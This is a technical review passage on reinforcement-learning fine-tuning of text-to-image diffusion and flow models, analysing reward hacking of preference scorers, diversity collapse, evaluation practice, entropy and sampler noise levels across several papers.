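A rising proxy reward doesn't by itself show that a generator has improved, so researchers usually also test it on prompts unrelated to the training task, using scorers that were not used in training. For example, a generator trained to draw the requested number of giraffes is also given the DrawBench prompts, and the scorers rate how good the images look and how well they match the prompts. If those ratings fall while the counting reward rises, training has probably harmed the generator's other abilities.

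This works less well when the proxy is itself a preference score, because the held-out scorers resemble it. HPSv2 and PickScore were trained on different datasets, but both datasets record which of two images for a prompt someone preferred. HPSv2 and a second preference scorer in *Don't Settle at the Mode!* even start from the same CLIP network. If the people whose choices trained two scorers both like glossy pictures, or if the two networks miss the same flaws, an exploit that raises one score can raise the other. When Chen and colleagues trained FLUX with Flow-GRPO on HPS-v2.1 alone, two held-out scores, ImageReward and Q-Align, rose slightly, while style coverage fell by three quarters and GenEval fell from 0.663 to 0.517.

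Held-out scores can also disagree. Unlike preference scores, the LAION aesthetic score does not depend on the prompt, as *T-DIG* notes. If a picture becomes prettier but less faithful to the prompt, its aesthetic score could therefore rise while its preference scores fall.

*GRPO-Guard* (Wang, Liang and colleagues, 2025) computes a gold score by dividing the trained model's HPSv2, ImageReward and UnifiedReward scores by the base model's and averaging the three ratios, so the base model scores 1. It computes all three scores on the PickScore test prompts, even when training used GenEval or text legibility, so the gold score shows side effects on general prompts.

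The average can hide flaws in the images, as one of their runs shows. When they trained Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium on PickScore with Flow-GRPO, HPSv2 rose from 0.293 to 0.329, ImageReward from 1.06 to 1.40 and UnifiedReward from 3.31 to 3.46. The ratios are 1.12, 1.32 and 1.05, which average to a gold score of 1.16. That suggests a clear improvement, but faces had become nearly identical across seeds, and bodies were distorted. All three scorers rate single images, so no weighting of them could have detected the similarity between faces.

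The gold score also depends on ImageReward's zero point, which is arbitrary. ImageReward accounts for about two thirds of the gain, and its scores can be negative. Adding 1 to every ImageReward score would lower the gold score from 1.16 to 1.11 without changing any of ImageReward's comparisons between images. Reporting the three scores separately avoids this problem.

Human comparison is the best test of whether images improved, but one image per prompt can't reveal diversity collapse. Chen and colleagues showed 20 people one image per method for each of 100 prompts, without saying which method had made it. In a second study, which used DivGenBench prompts, people chose the model that best reflected the requested variety. For tone, they ranked FLUX above DanceGRPO and DanceGRPO above Flow-GRPO, the same order as the benchmark's metric.

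The human study in the supplement to *GRPO-Guard* covers 100 pairs of images for the GenEval and text tasks but omits PickScore, the task where the gold score did not match how the pictures looked. With 100 pairs, a win rate near 50% has a margin of error of about ten percentage points, so a study of this size can confirm severe damage but not small differences.

### What counts as a fair comparison?

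Diversity usually falls during training, so comparisons between methods depend on when training stops. For example, if method A has a reward of 0.80 and a diversity of 0.50 after 300 steps, while method B has 0.90 and 0.40, A looks better at preserving diversity at equal steps. But B may have passed a reward of 0.80 at step 100, when its diversity was still 0.55, so B is more diverse at equal reward. If each of B's steps takes four times as long, an equal-compute comparison matches A's step 300 with B's step 75. B might have a reward of 0.75 and a diversity of 0.58 there, which is a lower reward but higher diversity than A's.

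Published comparisons differ in whether they match models on reward. Chen and colleagues trained Flow-GRPO and DanceGRPO for 300 steps each. They trained their own method, D²-Align, for 20 steps, after 3,000 steps spent learning a correction to the reward. D²-Align ended with a lower HPS than the other two, so part of its advantage in diversity may come from less optimization. Liu, Li and colleagues compare checkpoints with about the same reward, which is better, but equal PickScores don't guarantee equal quality, since one model's score may come from reward hacking.

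The choice of baseline matters just as much. Liu, Huang and colleagues left the KL penalty out of Flow-GRPO because the penalty slows the rise in quality too much for a direct comparison. The 13% to 18% gains in diversity they report are therefore relative to a version of Flow-GRPO without its main protection against collapse. Methods can also differ in how much compute they use. For example, one component of DRIFT generates twice as many candidate images as it trains on, which makes each training epoch 28% longer.

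Changing the test prompts can reverse a ranking. With Stable Diffusion v1.5 trained on HPSv2, DiverseGRPO had a higher Vendi score than DRIFT on 40 prompts (48.7 against 45.9), but DRIFT scored higher on 100 prompts (65.6 against 62.2). The untrained model's score also rose, from 79 on 40 prompts to 94 on 100. Guidance and the sampler can also affect diversity, so models being compared need the same settings.

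### What a study should report

A reader needs at least the following to judge whether a training method avoids both problems:

- Results for the base model and for a baseline with a tuned KL penalty, under the same prompts, seeds, guidance, sampler and number of steps.
- Reward, quality and diversity at several checkpoints, along with the compute used, so that readers can compare methods at equal reward as well as at equal cost.
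- Two diversity measures calculated separately for each prompt, with the formula, the embedding network and the number of seeds. At least one should have played no part in training.
- Individual scores from held-out scorers, including a test of prompt fidelity that does not depend on learned preferences.
- A blind human comparison of single images for quality, and another of whole sets for variety, in which people count variants of a named attribute.
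- Unselected sets of images for the same prompts and seeds before and after training.

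## What happens to the images in long training?

Long training on a preference score tends to make images glossy, less faithful to their prompts and more alike. With rule-based rewards such as text legibility, qualities the rule doesn't measure tend to get worse. The evidence comes mainly from six papers with quite different settings.

| Study | Generator | Reward | Training length | KL penalty |
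|---|---|---|---|---|
| Xue and colleagues | FLUX.1-dev, Stable Diffusion v1.4 | HPS, with and without CLIP score | not stated; sample images up to iteration 300 | off |
| Chen and colleagues | FLUX.1-dev | HPS, with and without CLIP score | over 250 steps for the GRPO runs | not stated |
| Liu, Li and colleagues | Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium and v1.5 | PickScore or HPSv2 | not stated | off, and on with β = 0.001 |
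| Liu, Huang and colleagues | Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium, FLUX.1-dev | PickScore or HPSv3 | not stated; sample images from step 720 | off |
| Wang and colleagues | Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium | GenEval, PickScore or text legibility | 1,860, 1,020 and 480 steps | off |
| Wang and colleagues | FLUX.1-dev | GenEval or text legibility | 1,260 and 540 steps | off |
| Hong and colleagues | Janus-Pro | HPS, object detector or prompt-matching model | about 3,000 steps | not stated |

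Stable Diffusion v1.4 and v1.5 are older diffusion models, and Janus-Pro is autoregressive, so it builds a picture piece by piece instead of denoising it. The other generators use flow matching. The number of images per step also varies between papers, so step counts are only a rough guide to the amount of training.

### Preference rewards and the "oily" look

When Xue and colleagues trained FLUX on HPS alone, both preference scores rose and both measures of prompt fidelity fell.

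| Generator | Training reward | HPS | PickScore | CLIP score | GenEval |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| FLUX.1-dev | none | 0.304 | 0.224 | 0.405 | 0.659 |
| FLUX.1-dev | HPS | 0.372 | 0.230 | 0.376 | 0.561 |
| FLUX.1-dev | HPS and CLIP | 0.343 | 0.228 | 0.427 | 0.687 |
| Stable Diffusion v1.4 | none | 0.239 | 0.202 | 0.363 | 0.421 |
| Stable Diffusion v1.4 | HPS | 0.365 | 0.217 | 0.380 | 0.521 |
| Stable Diffusion v1.4 | HPS and CLIP | 0.335 | 0.215 | 0.395 | 0.522 |

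Adding CLIP as a second reward raised FLUX's prompt fidelity above its starting level but reduced the gain in HPS by about 40%. The two scores have different scales, so Xue and colleagues calculated a separate advantage for each and added the advantages.

Stable Diffusion v1.4 improved on every measure, even with HPS alone. One likely reason is that it started out much worse than FLUX at following prompts. HPS partly reflects how well an image fits its prompt, so a weak generator can raise its score by drawing the right objects. FLUX had less to gain that way, so more of its improvement may have had to come from how its images looked.

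Results on two sizes of Janus-Pro fit this explanation. Hong and colleagues trained both on HPS and had GPT-4o rate the images for realism. The 1-billion-parameter model's rating rose from 0.355 to 0.452, while the 7-billion-parameter model's fell from 0.547 to 0.475. These results suggest that a reward can help a weak generator and harm a strong one, though two pairs of models are limited evidence.

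The "oily" look consists of smooth, shiny surfaces and an overworked finish. Xue and colleagues illustrate it with the prompt "A photo of cup", for which the model trained on HPS alone makes an unnatural picture. Training with CLIP as well makes the picture more natural. In their snapshots of FLUX between iterations 0 and 300, the colors get brighter and the details richer.

Chen and colleagues traced the gloss to the reward. A generator prompted for a minimalist picture produced an oily, heavily rendered one, which a person rated low but HPS scored high. When they added "realistic" to the prompt and left a glossy image unchanged, its HPS score dropped. HPS evidently detects that such an image doesn't look real, but this affects the score too little unless the prompt asks for realism.

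Their method, D²-Align, builds a correction of this kind into the reward. HPS measures the similarity between an embedding of the image and an embedding e of the prompt. D²-Align shifts the prompt's embedding using a learned vector b:

e₊ = normalize(e + b), e₋ = normalize(e − b), ẽ = e₋ + ω(e₊ − e₋)

with ω = 1.5. Chen and colleagues first keep the generator fixed and look for the b that gives its images the highest score against ẽ. They then fix b and train the generator on the corrected score. This second stage doesn't use GRPO; it passes gradients from the scorer straight back into the generator.

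The resulting model had an HPS of 0.343 and a GenEval score of 0.636, slightly below the original FLUX's GenEval score of 0.663. The same training without the correction did worse on every measure compared, which is good evidence that the correction helps.

Chen and colleagues also trained FLUX with DanceGRPO on HPS alone, and GenEval fell to 0.522, so the loss of prompt fidelity appears reproducible. The benefit of adding CLIP is less certain. In their DanceGRPO run with both rewards, GenEval recovered only to 0.581, and the CLIP score ended at 0.286, below the original model's 0.315, even though CLIP was part of the reward. Flow-GRPO did better with the same two rewards, reaching 0.636 on GenEval and 0.317 on CLIP. Chen and colleagues point out that results with several rewards are sensitive to the reward weights.

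### How much variety disappears

The same FLUX runs lost variety in faces, styles, layouts and tones, according to Chen and colleagues' benchmark, DivGenBench.

| Model | Reward | Face similarity (lower is more varied) | Style coverage | Layout variety | Tone variety |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| FLUX.1-dev | none | 0.280 | 0.179 | 0.563 | 0.408 |
| DanceGRPO | HPS | 0.348 | 0.130 | 0.488 | 0.259 |
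| Flow-GRPO | HPS | 0.391 | 0.044 | 0.389 | 0.168 |
| DanceGRPO | HPS and CLIP | 0.252 | 0.108 | 0.523 | 0.344 |
| Flow-GRPO | HPS and CLIP | 0.276 | 0.133 | 0.506 | 0.316 |
| D²-Align | HPS | 0.251 | 0.253 | 0.636 | 0.412 |

Flow-GRPO lost far more diversity than DanceGRPO, although their HPS scores were almost the same (0.367 and 0.361). The reward a model reaches is therefore a poor predictor of how much diversity it has lost in training.

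Adding CLIP made faces at least as varied as in the original FLUX, but style, layout and tone remained less varied than before training. With DanceGRPO, style coverage was lower than after training on HPS alone.

The sample images show a loss of prompt fidelity as well as diversity. Models trained with either GRPO method drew nearly the same face for prompts that described different people. They produced their usual look when prompts asked for "low key" lighting or black and white, and they failed to draw some familiar characters, such as Iron Man.

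Liu, Li and colleagues measured how much images vary when they are generated from the same prompt with different seeds. Their baselines for Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium use groups of 24 images. The rewards below are on a scale from 0 to 1.

| Training | Reward | DreamSim diversity | CLIP diversity | Recall | Vendi score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None, scored with PickScore | 0.173 | 0.647 | 0.213 | 1.000 | 72.7 |
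| GRPO on PickScore | 0.735 | 0.376 | 0.097 | 0.069 | 36.2 |
| GRPO on PickScore, with KL penalty | 0.741 | 0.401 | 0.109 | 0.083 | 39.1 |
| None, scored with HPSv2 | 0.232 | 0.647 | 0.212 | 1.000 | 72.7 |
| GRPO on HPSv2 | 0.772 | 0.387 | 0.142 | 0.069 | 33.8 |
| GRPO on HPSv2, with KL penalty | 0.791 | 0.403 | 0.141 | 0.090 | 35.7 |

Without a KL penalty, DreamSim diversity fell by about 40% and the Vendi score by half or slightly more. Recall fell to 0.07, so the trained models' images covered about 7% of the original model's. A change of style alone can't explain the low recall, because the other measures fell too.

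A KL penalty with a weight of 0.001 preserved less than a tenth of the DreamSim diversity that was lost without it. It did not lower the final reward either, so the weight was probably too small to restrain the model much. These results provide little evidence about the effects of stronger penalties.

In the paper's sample pictures, the baselines repeat the same animal breeds, poses and backgrounds. But the only quality measure in these experiments is the reward itself, so we can't tell from the numbers whether individual images also got worse. Liu, Li and colleagues warn that training on PickScore may also make sexual or otherwise unsafe images more common, even when the prompt is innocent, because PickScore's own training data include many unsafe prompts.

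The collapse in diversity doesn't seem to depend on flow matching. Training Stable Diffusion v1.5 on PickScore cut its DreamSim diversity from 0.748 to 0.380, a larger drop than the flow model's, so converting an ODE sampler into an SDE sampler can't be the whole cause.

### Rule-based rewards

Rule-based rewards can cause more obvious damage. In Wang and colleagues' text-legibility run on Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium, lettering filled more and more of the picture. By the end of training, the words were correct, but the scene around them had lost detail and variety and no longer matched the rest of the prompt. The reward compares only the letters, so a generator can replace a bakery with a blank wall behind its sign without lowering its score. Large lettering is also presumably easier for the software to read.

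Scenes also became bare. Wang and colleagues looked at the finished image that the network implicitly predicts at each denoising step. For a picture of a dog and a table, the over-trained model predicted little more than those two objects even at high noise, when the original model still included a wider setting. The over-trained model appeared to settle the layout too early. It had also become worse at the end of denoising, leaving noise and artifacts where the original model would have added fine detail.

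FLUX trained with DanceGRPO developed horizontal and vertical stripes, which neither rule-based reward penalizes.

The problems were milder in Wang and colleagues' PickScore run, which produced near-identical faces and distorted bodies. A preference score probably penalizes stripes and empty scenes, which people dislike, but not a face that recurs across images.

All of these runs left out the KL penalty, so they don't contradict Flow-GRPO's report of very little reward hacking.

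### Do different rewards cause different damage?

Hong and colleagues compared rewards more systematically by training Janus-Pro on each one separately and tracking eight scores. Besides HPS, they used the object detector Grounding DINO and a vision-language model fine-tuned to judge whether an image matches its prompt.

Training on HPS raised aesthetic scores but lowered scores for correct objects and prompt fidelity. Backgrounds became vivid and colors oversaturated. Training on either of the other two rewards raised that reward's own score but lowered preference and aesthetic scores. The pictures became simpler, with the requested objects in the center and less variety around them. Combining HPS with the detector gave steadier, more moderate gains, but the colors were still oversaturated.

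This agrees well with the flow-matching results, where HPS made FLUX's images glossier and less faithful to their prompts, and the rule-based rewards led Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium to produce bare scenes. Janus-Pro works very differently from these two models, so the agreement suggests that these symptoms come largely from the rewards.

Hong and colleagues also found structural errors with every reward, such as bent tennis rackets, extra limbs and a human body with a bear's head. They call this a universal failure. However, their artifact detector gave roughly the same scores throughout training, so there is stronger evidence that these rewards fail to remove such errors than that training on them makes the errors more common.

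The proposed remedy, ArtifactReward, adds an extra reward equal to the probability that a vision-language model answers "no" when asked whether a picture contains unrealistic artifacts. The wording of the question was tuned on about 200 example images. Training with HPS alone lowered the larger Janus-Pro's realism rating from 0.547 to 0.475, while training with both rewards raised it to 0.661. Adding ArtifactReward also reduced the aesthetic rating from 0.653 to 0.582, partly because colors became less saturated. The realism rating comes from another AI model, so it is weaker evidence than a human study would be.

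### When does the damage appear?

Diversity seems to decline from early in training, before individual images look bad. Liu, Li and colleagues plotted the region that a model's images occupy in DreamSim's embedding space at successive stages of GRPO training, and the region shrank steadily. In Liu, Huang and colleagues' training curves, plain Flow-GRPO reached about the same quality as their own method, DiverseGRPO, but lost diversity much faster. They describe the sameness as a problem of the later stages, which is probably when viewers start to notice the gradual loss.

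Visible damage to individual images comes later, and its timing depends on the reward. Wang and colleagues place the start of the decline around the middle of training. Their text-legibility run lasted only 480 steps, so the decline probably began within a few hundred steps. Hong and colleagues' HPS run lasted longer, and its scores collapsed shortly after step 1,200. Stopping early can therefore prevent much of the damage to quality but is less effective at preserving diversity.

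Liu, Huang and colleagues offer a simple model of the loss of diversity. Suppose the images for a prompt fall into several kinds, or modes, such as different viewpoints. Mode k makes up a share w_k of the images and has an average reward r_k. Training then changes the shares according to

dw_k/dτ = w_k·(r_k − r̄)

where τ is training time and r̄ is the average reward over all images. Modes with above-average rewards grow and the others shrink, until only the best one remains.

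A worked example shows why this can greatly reduce diversity for very little gain in reward. The example has three equally common modes with rewards of 0, 0.9 and 1. The effective number of modes below is the exponential of the entropy of their shares, as in the Vendi score.

| Training time τ | Shares of the three modes | Average reward | Effective number of modes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 33%, 33%, 33% | 0.633 | 3.0 |
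| 5 | 0.4%, 37.6%, 62.0% | 0.958 | 2.0 |
| 30 | 0%, 4.7%, 95.3% | 0.995 | 1.2 |

By τ = 5, training has removed the bad mode and gained most of the available reward. After that, it mainly removes a mode that is nearly as good as the best one, so the reward curve would look almost flat even as images from that mode visibly disappeared.

In GRPO, the second phase could be faster than in the table, because dividing by the group's standard deviation enlarges small differences in reward. The equation also assumes fixed modes with fixed rewards, but a real network can start producing new kinds of image, and a change that helps one mode can alter the others.

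New or rare kinds of image still appear late in training. At step 720 of a DiverseGRPO run, an unusual side view of an elephant appeared, and the method's bonus for rare images helped keep such views in later samples. Plain GRPO has no such bonus, so rare views remain only if they score well.

Most of these measurements come from generators released in 2024. Even Liu, Li and colleagues' paper, revised in late 2026, uses Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium as its only flow-matching model. Ban and colleagues found reward hacking in FLUX.2-dev, which indicates that the problem persists in at least one newer generator. But they didn't train with GRPO, so their results don't show how much variety newer generators lose under it.

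## Why can diversity collapse while per-step entropy stays constant?

Researchers who train language models with reinforcement learning often track entropy, a measure of how spread out a probability distribution is, because a fall can mean that the model has stopped sampling alternatives. This check doesn't work for flow-matching image generators. Each denoising step is sampled from a Gaussian, and training can shift its mean but not its width, so the entropy of a step stays the same even if every seed produces the same face.

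### The entropy of one step

Each step of the SDE sampler draws from a Gaussian with variance σ_t²Δ in each of its D numbers, so its entropy is

H_step = (D/2)·log(2πe·σ_t²Δ)

The network's weights affect only the mean of each step's Gaussian, and moving a Gaussian without changing its width leaves its entropy unchanged. Tan, Liu and colleagues (2026) prove this for the sampler Flow-GRPO uses in *When Policy Entropy Constraint Fails*. Entropy differs between steps because the schedule adds more noise at some times than at others, and the E-GRPO method uses those differences to choose which steps to train on.

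A language model outputs a probability for every possible next token, so training can change the whole shape of the distribution. If the model is choosing between two equally likely tokens and training makes one of them 95% likely, the entropy falls from 0.69 to 0.20. *What Broke & Why* (2026) describes a search agent whose token entropy fell from 0.188 to 0.070 over 250 training steps. *Revisiting Entropy in Reinforcement Learning for Large Reasoning Models* (2025) attributes such falls mainly to tokens with positive advantages, which training makes still more likely.

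### Step, trajectory and final image

A trajectory consists of the starting noise and every later state. Its entropy is the sum of the parts:

H(trajectory) = H(x_1) + Σ H_step

The starting noise always comes from the same Gaussian and the step entropies are constant, so the entropy of the whole trajectory is constant too. The final image is only the last state, however, and its entropy is

H(x_0) = H(trajectory) − H(earlier states | x_0)

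The last term is the remaining uncertainty about the route once the final image is known. Training can raise it by making many routes end in similar images. The entropy of the final image then falls by the same amount.

A sampler with one step and one number is enough to show this. Let the starting noise x_1 have variance 1, and let

x_0 = k·x_1 + 0.3ε

where ε is fresh noise with variance 1. Training can change k, which sets the mean of the step, but not the 0.3. The final variance is k² + 0.09.

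| | k = 0.95 | k = 0.3 |
|---|---|---|
| Variance of x_0 | 0.9925 | 0.18 |
| Entropy of the step | 0.215 | 0.215 |
| Entropy of the trajectory | 1.634 | 1.634 |
| Entropy of x_0 | 1.415 | 0.562 |
| Entropy of x_1, given x_0 | 0.219 | 1.072 |

Lowering k removes more than four fifths of the final variance without changing the entropy of each step or of the whole trajectory. Even at k = 0, a variance of 0.09 would remain because the last step always adds noise. In a real sampler, this noise is fine-grained, so it would not keep faces or compositions varied.

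### Perceptual entropy

Tan and colleagues trained FLUX.1-dev on PickScore with Flow-GRPO and then generated 100 images for each of 85 prompts. The average distance between images in the feature space of DINO, a vision network, fell from 0.70 to 0.54, and the Vendi score fell from 5.14 to 2.82.

The paper's training plots show constant per-step entropy. The noise schedule fixes this entropy, so the flat line confirms that the code works as intended but adds no evidence about diversity. The same is probably true of the nearly constant variance reported in latent space, the compressed form of the image that these generators denoise. The appendix defines that variance as the spread of the next state given the current one, which the schedule also fixes.

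They propose a different quantity, perceptual entropy. Let m be the mean of a step under the model that produced the rollout, and let φ turn a latent into a picture and then into features from an encoder such as DINO or PickScore's. Then

H_perc = average of ‖φ(x_s) − φ(m)‖²/(2σ_t²Δ) + constant

Perceptual entropy measures how much the noise of a single step changes the encoder's features. It does not compare images from different seeds. For small steps, the change in features is proportional to the noise, so the noise level cancels out of the formula, leaving the encoder's sensitivity to small disturbances around the states the model visits. In the one-number example, with x itself as the feature, perceptual entropy would be the same at k = 0.95 and k = 0.3. It is therefore not a direct measure of diversity, and experiments are needed to test whether raising it preserves variety.

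Tan and colleagues built two methods on it:

- Perc-EC adds perceptual entropy, multiplied by a weight λ, to each image's reward before GRPO calculates the advantages.
- Perc-VC penalizes the difference between the step's log-probability in feature space and its log-probability in latent space.

The latent log-probability averages to a constant for the same reason that step entropy is constant. Both methods therefore reward the same thing on average, and their formulas differ mainly in how much random variation they add to the reward.

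The table shows results for FLUX. The perceptual methods here used PickScore's encoder in training, so the two DINO columns are computed with a network that was not used in training.

| Training | PickScore | ImageReward | DINO distance | Vendi score (DINO) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.226 | 1.089 | 0.70 | 5.14 |
| Flow-GRPO | 0.243 | 1.375 | 0.54 | 2.82 |
| Flow-GRPO with KL penalty | 0.233 | 1.289 | 0.61 | 3.64 |
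| Flow-GRPO with step-entropy bonus | 0.240 | 1.362 | 0.53 | 2.74 |
| Perc-VC, λ = 0.03 | 0.246 | 1.489 | 0.61 | 3.61 |
| Perc-EC, λ = 0.05 | 0.240 | 1.446 | 0.66 | 4.10 |
| Perc-EC, λ = 0.10 | 0.235 | 1.340 | 0.78 | 6.41 |

The ordinary entropy bonus did not preserve diversity, as the formula predicts. Because per-step entropy is constant, rewarding it has no average effect on the model's weights, although estimating it from samples adds noise to training. When Tan and colleagues tried the same bonus with DDPO, diversity still declined at a bonus weight of 0.05, and training became unstable at 0.10.

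Perc-VC at λ = 0.03 had the strongest result in the table, beating plain Flow-GRPO on both reward and diversity. Perc-EC at λ = 0.10 produced more varied images than the original model. In a blind comparison of image sets, people chose Perc-EC as more diverse in 82% of judgments and Flow-GRPO in 8%. The two were close on quality, with 38% choosing Perc-EC and 43% choosing Flow-GRPO. The study had only 20 participants and 20 pairs of image sets.

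It is less clear that perceptual entropy caused the improvement in diversity. In one ablation, Tan and colleagues kept the Perc-EC setup at λ = 0.05 but used ordinary per-step entropy in the reward instead. DINO distance was 0.61, compared with 0.66 for Perc-EC and 0.54 for plain Flow-GRPO, so more than half of the improvement occurred with a bonus that amounts to random noise. Noisy rewards may slow the collapse, or the runs may differ in some other way. Repeated runs would help separate these explanations.

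The results on Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium don't show how Perc-EC or Flow-GRPO affects diversity, because Tan and colleagues give diversity scores for this model only before training. Perc-EC reached 0.97 on GenEval, compared with 0.95 in the original Flow-GRPO paper, but Wang and Yu also got 0.97 from Flow-GRPO with a KL penalty.

### Does reverse KL explain the collapse?

Tan and colleagues attribute the collapse to "mode-seeking" optimization, which concentrates the model's images in a single high-reward mode. They define a target distribution p_A by reweighting the old model's trajectories by exp(A), where A is the advantage, and show that the policy gradient before clipping is the gradient of

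−KL(p_θ ‖ p_A) + KL(p_θ ‖ p_old)

They read the first term as pulling the model toward a few high-reward images, and the second as a regularizer that keeps it near the old model. The identity is correct, but the second term has the wrong sign for a regularizer, because training maximizes this expression and a positive KL term therefore rewards distance from the old model.

Expanding the first term makes its role clear:

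−KL(p_θ ‖ p_A) = E[A] − KL(p_θ ‖ p_old) − log Z

Here E[A] is the expected advantage under the current model, and Z is a constant that makes the probabilities in p_A add up to 1. The first term includes a pull toward the old model, which the second term cancels exactly. Their sum is E[A] − log Z, so the result means only that the policy gradient raises the expected advantage. In GRPO, only clipping, small updates or a separate KL penalty can keep the model close to the old one.

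Calling reverse KL "mode-seeking" doesn't explain much either, because a model flexible enough to match the target would minimize reverse KL by keeping every mode. Reverse KL favors dropping modes when the model can't represent the target, for example when it has to fit a single Gaussian to two separate peaks. *TMPO* (2026), which proposes a training method based on forward KL, argues that under reverse KL a model can drop a mode without penalty, because a mode with zero probability adds zero to the sum. But the dropped mode's probability moves to the remaining modes and increases their contribution. If the target gives two modes 50% each and the model puts everything on one, that mode contributes log 2, or 0.69, whereas matching the target gives a total of zero.

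*KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning is Designed to Mode Collapse* (GX-Chen, Prakash and colleagues, 2025) also finds that the usual intuition about the two directions of KL does not carry over well to reinforcement learning. In its analysis, how many modes survive depends mostly on the strength of the KL penalty and on how differences in reward compare with differences in the reference model's probabilities. These factors determine the reward-tilted distribution, which training with a KL penalty would ideally produce.

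Part of Tan and colleagues' argument holds up. The target comes from the old model's own samples, so the model can't be rewarded for a kind of image it no longer produces.

### How one mode takes over

The model of competing modes that Liu, Huang and colleagues proposed in the DiverseGRPO paper explains the collapse more simply, without any KL terms. Under their mode-growth equation,

dw_k/dτ = w_k·(r_k − r̄)

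a mode's share w_k grows if its average reward r_k is above the overall average r̄. For any two modes, the equation gives

d/dτ log(w_1/w_2) = r_1 − r_2

The ratio between the shares therefore grows exponentially, however small the difference in reward. Suppose sunset beaches earn an average reward of 0.80, noon beaches earn 0.79, and each starts with half of the images. At training time τ = 294, sunsets make up 95% of the images. The model has lost most of its variety, while the average reward has risen only from 0.795 to 0.7995, a gain that few people would notice.

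GRPO divides by the group's standard deviation, which can speed this up. If scores within each mode have a standard deviation of 0.05, sunsets take over about 20 times as fast.

Diversity can collapse without the steps getting narrower. At high noise, a half-formed picture of a beach might still become either a noon or a sunset scene. GRPO moves the mean of each step toward the sampled values that led to higher-scoring images, so if those images are mostly sunsets, the mean shifts toward sunset. After many updates, starting noises that once led to noon lead to sunset, even though the sampler adds as much noise as before.

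The equation assumes that the modes and their rewards are fixed, that training can adjust each mode's share independently, and that updates use exact averages instead of estimates from groups of, say, 24 images. It also leaves out the KL penalty.

Another hidden assumption concerns the learning rule. Sinha, Elango and Liu (2026), in *Expected Return Causes Outcome-Level Mode Collapse in Reinforcement Learning*, analyze a model that gives each outcome an adjustable score and converts the scores to probabilities with a softmax. Ordinary gradient ascent on the expected reward then gives

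d/dτ log(w_i/w_j) = w_i·(r_i − r̄) − w_j·(r_j − r̄)

Each mode's update is now multiplied by its share, which further favors common modes. Take three modes with rewards of 1, 0.9 and 0 and shares of 5%, 60% and 35%. In the mode-growth equation, the best mode immediately gains on the second-best. Under the softmax rule, it falls further behind at first, because its update is 0.05 × 0.41 = 0.02 while the second-best mode's is 0.60 × 0.31 = 0.19. *A Theory of Policy Optimization in Post-Training* (2026) proves a related result for language models, that training can make optimal responses less likely even with exact gradients and a separate parameter for every response.

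The two rules also differ when two modes are equally good. Their ratio stays constant under the mode-growth equation, but under the softmax rule the more common mode grows relative to the other as long as worse modes remain. Sinha and colleagues tested GRPO on a grid with four equally rewarded regions, and the policy put most of its probability on one of them, even with an entropy bonus. This result fits the softmax rule better, though random variation between samples could also cause it. An image generator follows neither rule exactly, so the mode that survives need not be the one with the highest average reward.

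DiverseGRPO provides a partial test of the mode-growth account. It sorts the images for a prompt into clusters and adds a bonus proportional to √(N/n_k), where N is the number of images and n_k is the size of the image's cluster. If each cluster were a mode, the bonus weight of 0.7 that Liu, Huang and colleagues used would hold the two beaches at about 50.5% and 49.5%. In their runs, diversity still declined, though more slowly than with plain Flow-GRPO, so competition between fixed modes probably doesn't explain all of the decline. Images may also grow more alike within each mode, which the bonus could miss because the method divides even a very uniform group into clusters.

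### Would a learned variance help?

If the network could set the width of each step, step entropy could rise and fall, and an entropy bonus could influence it. *ReinFlow* (2025) does this for robot control by training a small network to choose how much noise to add while the main network learns the task. The noise shrinks by itself as the success rate approaches 100%, much as token entropy falls in language models, and an entropy bonus can raise it again.

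However, more noise per step would not necessarily preserve diversity in the finished generator. In the one-number example, suppose k has fallen to 0.3 but training has raised the noise coefficient from 0.3 to 0.95. The variance of x_0 is back at 0.9925, but it drops to 0.09 if the sampler then removes the noise and keeps the mean. ReinFlow discards its noise network after training, and Flow-GRPO also tests with a deterministic sampler, so diversity has to come from the starting noise.

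*ExploreNet* (Li, Han and colleagues, 2026) applies learned noise to Flow-GRPO on Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium. A second network takes the current latent, the time and the prompt as input and predicts a separate noise scale for each number in the latent. It learns to produce groups whose rewards differ widely, while a KL term keeps its noise close to Flow-GRPO's. The network makes each update take 25% longer and is not used to generate images after training.

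ExploreNet roughly doubles the average noise variance but barely changes step entropy, because entropy depends on the sum of the logarithms of the noise scales, and the method sets the average of these logarithms to zero before clipping extreme values. It learns where to put the noise, and Li and colleagues found that it favors the parts of the latent that most affect the picture.

Li and colleagues also tested uniform noise with the same average variance, which does raise step entropy. In single runs on GenEval2, a newer benchmark for following complex prompts, uniform noise scored 0.437, ordinary Flow-GRPO 0.498 and ExploreNet 0.567. ExploreNet's lead over Flow-GRPO held across three training seeds, and people preferred its images in 66% of comparisons, counting each tie as half a win. These tests cover prompt fidelity and the quality of single images, but they did not measure how much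 images of the same prompt differ between seeds, so it is unknown whether learned noise reduces diversity collapse.

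## How much noise is needed, and at which denoising steps?

The SDE sampler has to add enough noise to affect the reward, but not so much that it severely degrades the images. For Flow-GRPO the best level is about a = 0.7, and most of the gain in reward seems to come from training the early, noisy steps. The effect of noise on diversity is much less clear, because nearly all of the experiments measured only reward.

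### Too little noise and too much

Liu and colleagues varied the noise level a while training Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium on text legibility. The reward rose slowly at a = 0.1 and faster as they increased a to 0.7, but raising it to 1.0 brought no further benefit. With still more noise, the images were so bad that they earned zero reward, and training failed because a group of equal rewards gives no signal. Wang and Yu also found that 0.7 worked best on this task, both for Flow-GRPO and for their own sampler, CPS, and that neither learned properly at 0.1.

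It may seem odd that low noise does so much harm, because Flow-GRPO gives every image its own starting noise and the images in a group would differ anyway. But training can't adjust the starting noise. It can only adjust the denoising steps, and the gradient for a step is proportional to

A·ξ/(σ_t√Δ)

where A is the advantage and ξ is the step's fresh noise. If the differences in reward come mostly from the starting noise, A has little to do with ξ. Cutting a from 0.7 to 0.1 then leaves the average gradient about the same but makes its random error up to seven times as large, so an equally precise update could need up to 49 times as many images.

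DanceGRPO's constant noise level also has a useful middle range. When Xue and colleagues trained FLUX with less noise than the usual 0.3, the reward was considerably lower. Levels above 0.3 sometimes gave noisy images after training. They test with an ODE sampler, which adds no noise, so the noise in these images must come from the network itself. Perhaps the network had adapted to the noisy states it was trained on. Xue and colleagues also tried schedules that lower the noise over time, as older diffusion models do, and saw no significant difference in quality.

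### Where the two schedules put their noise

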